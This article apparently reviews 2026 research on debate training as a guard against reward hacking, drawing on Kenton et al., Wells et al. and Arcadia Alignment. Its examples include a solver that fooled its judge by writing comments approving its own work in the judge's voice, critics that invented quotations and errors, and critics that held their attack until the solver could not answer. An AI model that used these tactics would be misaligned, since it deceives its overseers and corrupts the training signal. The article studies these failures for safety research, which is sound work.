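If a solver gets a fraction $q = 0.7$ of its answers right, and earns an average reward of $a = 0.9$ for right answers and $b = 0.4$ for wrong ones, its overall average reward is 0.75. It can raise this to 0.80 by getting 80% of its answers right, or to 0.81 by making its wrong answers more convincing, so that $b$ rises to 0.6. Researchers call the second method judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. Judge hacking also weakens the incentive to get more answers right, because the extra reward for a right answer, $a-b$, falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The critic is meant to prevent this by keeping $b$ low.

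Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The same model played the solver and the critic, with different instructions, and could think in private before writing in either role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model, which they left unchanged. It voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so one side's gain was again the other's loss.

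On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The solver started slightly below that score and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a separate run that rewarded the solver directly for correct answers. That run shows roughly how well the model could have done with a perfect judge.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems | What happened afterwards |
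|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers. With unrounded figures, the calculation is

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

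So the 45% corresponds to about two more correct answers in every hundred. The gain over training without a critic is unlikely to be due to chance, though the researchers' estimate of its reliability (99.87%) is too high because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% is less certain because there was only one run with true answers. If that run had peaked a point higher or lower, the figure would have been about 37% or 57%.

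The researchers consider it more important that accuracy didn't fall later. On questions without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked or when to stop training. But slower learning may explain part of this stability. The researchers made each training step four times smaller in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A run with equally small steps but no critic would show whether the critic prevents the decline or partly delays it. But when they matched solvers and critics from different stages of training, both seemed to have stopped improving well before the end, which suggests that the debate runs had settled.

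### What the solver and the critic learned

To measure how well the judge told right solutions from wrong ones, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let $h$ be the number of right solutions the judge approves, $n$ the number of wrong ones it rejects, $f$ the number of wrong ones it approves, and $m$ the number of right ones it rejects. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{hn - fm}{\sqrt{(h+f)(h+m)(n+f)(n+m)}}$$

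A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Like macro-F1, this measure gives a low score to a judge who approves almost everything. The table uses invented verdicts on 100 solutions, 75 of them right.

| Judge (invented numbers) | Right solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 69 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 84% | 0.55 |
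| After hacking | 74 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 76% | 0.17 |

The second judge's approval gives almost no information about any particular solution. In the real experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed level for much longer with one.

The transcripts show how the solver fooled the judge when there was no critic. The solver began writing comments that approved its own work, in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

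In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is finished by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The solver answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, which leaves only the choice of which of the first seven letters remain. But if $k$ of those seven remain, letter 9 could take any of $k+1$ places in the order or already be finished, and the correct total is 704. The solver wrote alongside its answer that the critic had found no flaws and that this was an easy win, and the judge called the reasoning sound.

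With a critic, the solver no longer did this, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty. The critic often correctly pointed out steps the solver had skipped. In one debate, the solver derived the smallest value of an expression from a condition on its three variables. The critic pointed out that no three positive numbers gave that value, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

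But the critic also became less honest. In one version of its instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions and treat the truth as its first duty. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether the numbers in a problem had to be real. Critics with more combative instructions ended up behaving the same way.

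The same training improved the solver and corrupted the critic because of how each was rewarded. The solver can choose its answer, and a right answer is usually easier to defend. The critic gets more reward whenever the solver looks wrong, so when the solver is right, only a misleading criticism raises the critic's reward. Training to win therefore favours the truth in roles where telling the truth is the easiest way to win.

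In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this. They compare the critic to a lawyer who has to make the strongest case regardless of the facts. After training, they would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate, so the critic may lie as long as the solver's answers improve.

### Word limits

The critic's lying did threaten the solver's accuracy when the critic's messages had no length limit. In preliminary runs, the messages kept getting longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to accept longer criticisms, as people may also have done when Liu and colleagues gave them wordier speeches.

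Kenton and colleagues therefore limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced its reward if it wrote more. They did not limit its private thinking. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes won too easily. The researchers think debate training will normally lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

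Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the 150-word limit may let some errors through, because a critic that finds a subtle error may need more words to explain it to a weaker judge. Even with the limit, the critic has an advantage, because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to prepare for every possible objection.

Other remedies worked less well. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the solver learned to fool it even faster. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its accuracy. Allowing draws, or using a critic that didn't learn along with the solver, worked no better than having no critic.

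A further experiment tested whether a critic could learn to persuade the judge of the truth. The researchers trained the critic on true answers and kept the solver fixed. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were too erratic to learn from.

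Letting the solver reply made no difference with the usual judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, adding a critic raised accuracy, and adding a reply from the solver raised it further, almost to the level of debates with the stronger judge. By contrast, extra rounds had done little for model judges in experiments without training.

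But it isn't clear that better arguments were the reason. When arguing before the weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. The solver's replies were full of capital letters and accusations. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a reply, so even a hostile exchange may have helped by directing its attention there.

### Models told to mislead

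In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first it followed the instruction, sometimes clumsily, and once wrote in its solution that it was supposed to be wrong. As training went on, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems normally. Its highest accuracy was close to that of solvers given ordinary instructions.

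This also happened without a critic, so the reward alone was enough, since solving a problem was apparently an easier way to convince the judge than inventing a convincing mistake. Debate still gave higher peak accuracy and kept the judge more reliable afterwards.

Training did not correct a critic that the researchers had told to mislead the judge. With the weaker judge, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge's verdicts got worse, although the solver's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

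These runs provide little evidence about a model that has a strong aim of its own. A model can easily drop an instruction to be wrong when following it reduces its reward. But a model that wanted to mislead people only on certain important questions might earn full reward in training and keep that aim. The researchers leave such cases to future work.

### Why other experiments found something different

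Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B as a solver and a critic on mathematics at about the same time. The solver became more accurate, and with the weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, it did better than a solver trained without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic sometimes agreed with the solver at first and attacked only in its last message, when the solver could no longer reply.

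The solver's reward formula shows how accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse. Suppose the critic's harshness lowers the chance of approval from 0.9 to 0.5 for right answers and from 0.4 to 0.1 for wrong ones. The judge now rejects half of the right answers, but a right answer still earns 0.4 more than a wrong one, so the solver still has an incentive to be right. Elasky and colleagues make the related point that approving a wrong solution teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The incentive disappears if the critic wins every time, which may be why accuracy collapsed in the Google DeepMind runs without word limits.

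Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the difficulty of the task. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues capped its reasoning at 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The Google DeepMind problems were harder, and the model had to learn both to solve them and to criticise solutions. But the length of the criticisms is probably at least as important. The Qwen critic could write several times 150 words, and it behaved much like the Google DeepMind critic did when it had no limit. Both studies therefore indicate that a critic allowed to write at length will exploit the judge.

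In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment asked whether the critic needs training at all. They didn't change any model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, and a weaker judge, such as Qwen3.6-35B, scored every pair. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted the best of $n$ solutions drawn at random from the pool. With $N$ solutions in the pool, the chance of submitting the one with the $k$-th lowest score is

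$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With a pool of 50, the judge's favourite solution has a 2% chance of being selected if $n$ is 1 and about 18% if $n$ is 10, so raising $n$ imitates training the solver to write solutions the judge prefers. The researchers could do the same for the critic separately, choosing the criticisms that hurt the solver's case most.

On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made the solver more successful with the judge but less accurate, another case of judge hacking. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. On abstract grid puzzles, selection helped even without a critic. But choosing the critic's most damaging criticisms instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference to the solver's accuracy on any task. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on formal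 proofs.

This seems to contradict the Google DeepMind finding that a critic has to learn along with the solver. Differences in method probably explain much of the conflict. Selection works on one problem at a time and can only choose among answers the model already writes. A solver in training can learn a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic may fail to expose it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't reveal such tricks. Its main analysis also covered only 28 problems, too few to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

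| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Task | Hard competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Programming, grid puzzles, formal proofs |
| Method | Training | Training | Selection among samples |
| Limit on the critic's messages | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens | No tight word limit, but no private thinking |
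| Solver's accuracy | Higher and stable | Higher with a weak judge | Usually higher with a critic |
| Critic | Exploited the judge unless restrained | Exploited the judge | Gained little from selection |

A smaller experiment failed altogether. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B on the protocol in which one debater splits a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had proved that this protocol favours honest debaters if both play well enough. In training, however, the debater that split the claims learned to exploit weaknesses in the other's estimates, or the two settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou conclude that a good strategy can exist without training finding it. That is true, but the model was so small that it sometimes failed to state a valid probability, which makes this result weak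 evidence about what larger models would learn.

### Questions that nobody can check

The judge in the Google DeepMind experiment could solve two thirds of the math problems by itself, which helped it check the arguments, and the solver's best accuracy was only 8 points higher. A person judging a research plan or a moral question may have no independent way to check the answer, and the gap in ability between that person and a much more capable AI could be far larger. Kenton and colleagues expect flattering or plausible arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones on such questions.

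Their task may have been unusually hard, though, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, regardless of the reasoning. Even if the critic found a flaw, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was right despite it. Pointing out a flaw could be enough when the flaw is itself a reason to reject the work, as in a proof or a safety plan.

The answer key also helped the researchers design the debate. They could see that long criticisms were harmful because accuracy collapsed. Without the key, they would still have noticed the critic winning almost every time. But if the solver and the critic were equally good at fooling the judge, the win rate could look normal while the answers got worse. For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge that takes no part in training. This could reveal tricks that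 work only on the weaker judge, but not errors that both judges share.

Tricks for persuading a judge may also generalize better than problem-solving skills. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver on a fifth of the problems, its ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical ability did. They suggest this is because a judge may have the same weakness on every problem, while each problem needs different mathematics. If so, a model trained on a few subjects in which the judge is easy to fool could learn tricks that it then uses in every subject.

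Bowman planned to train judges on many subjects where the answers are known and then use them on harder ones. He called it an open question whether their skill would carry over, and worried that people might have blind spots that practice can't remove. Carro and colleagues are doubtful about leaving people out, because the weaker models they tested as judges gained little from debate.

Even rare errors by the judge may matter more in training than one would expect. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied debaters that have to learn what the judge accepts, whereas earlier theory had mostly assumed that they know. The debaters never see the true answers, only the verdicts. In ordinary learning, where a learner sees the answers and $k$ of them are wrong, a good method makes about $k$ mistakes, plus an amount that matters less and less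 as $k$ grows. In debate, there are problems on which a learner would make at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, but makes at least

$$c \cdot d \cdot k$$

mistakes when $k$ verdicts are wrong, where $c$ is some fixed number. If $d$ is 10, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could leave the learner wrong around 10% of the time, depending on $c$. This is a worst case, so it doesn't predict what happens on typical questions.

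Lechner and colleagues also found problems that two opposing debaters can never learn but two cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can give the judge the most informative arguments, while opponents only try to win. But this assumes that the debaters want the right answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two models with bad aims could cooperate to fool the judge, so they would begin debate training before a model develops such aims.
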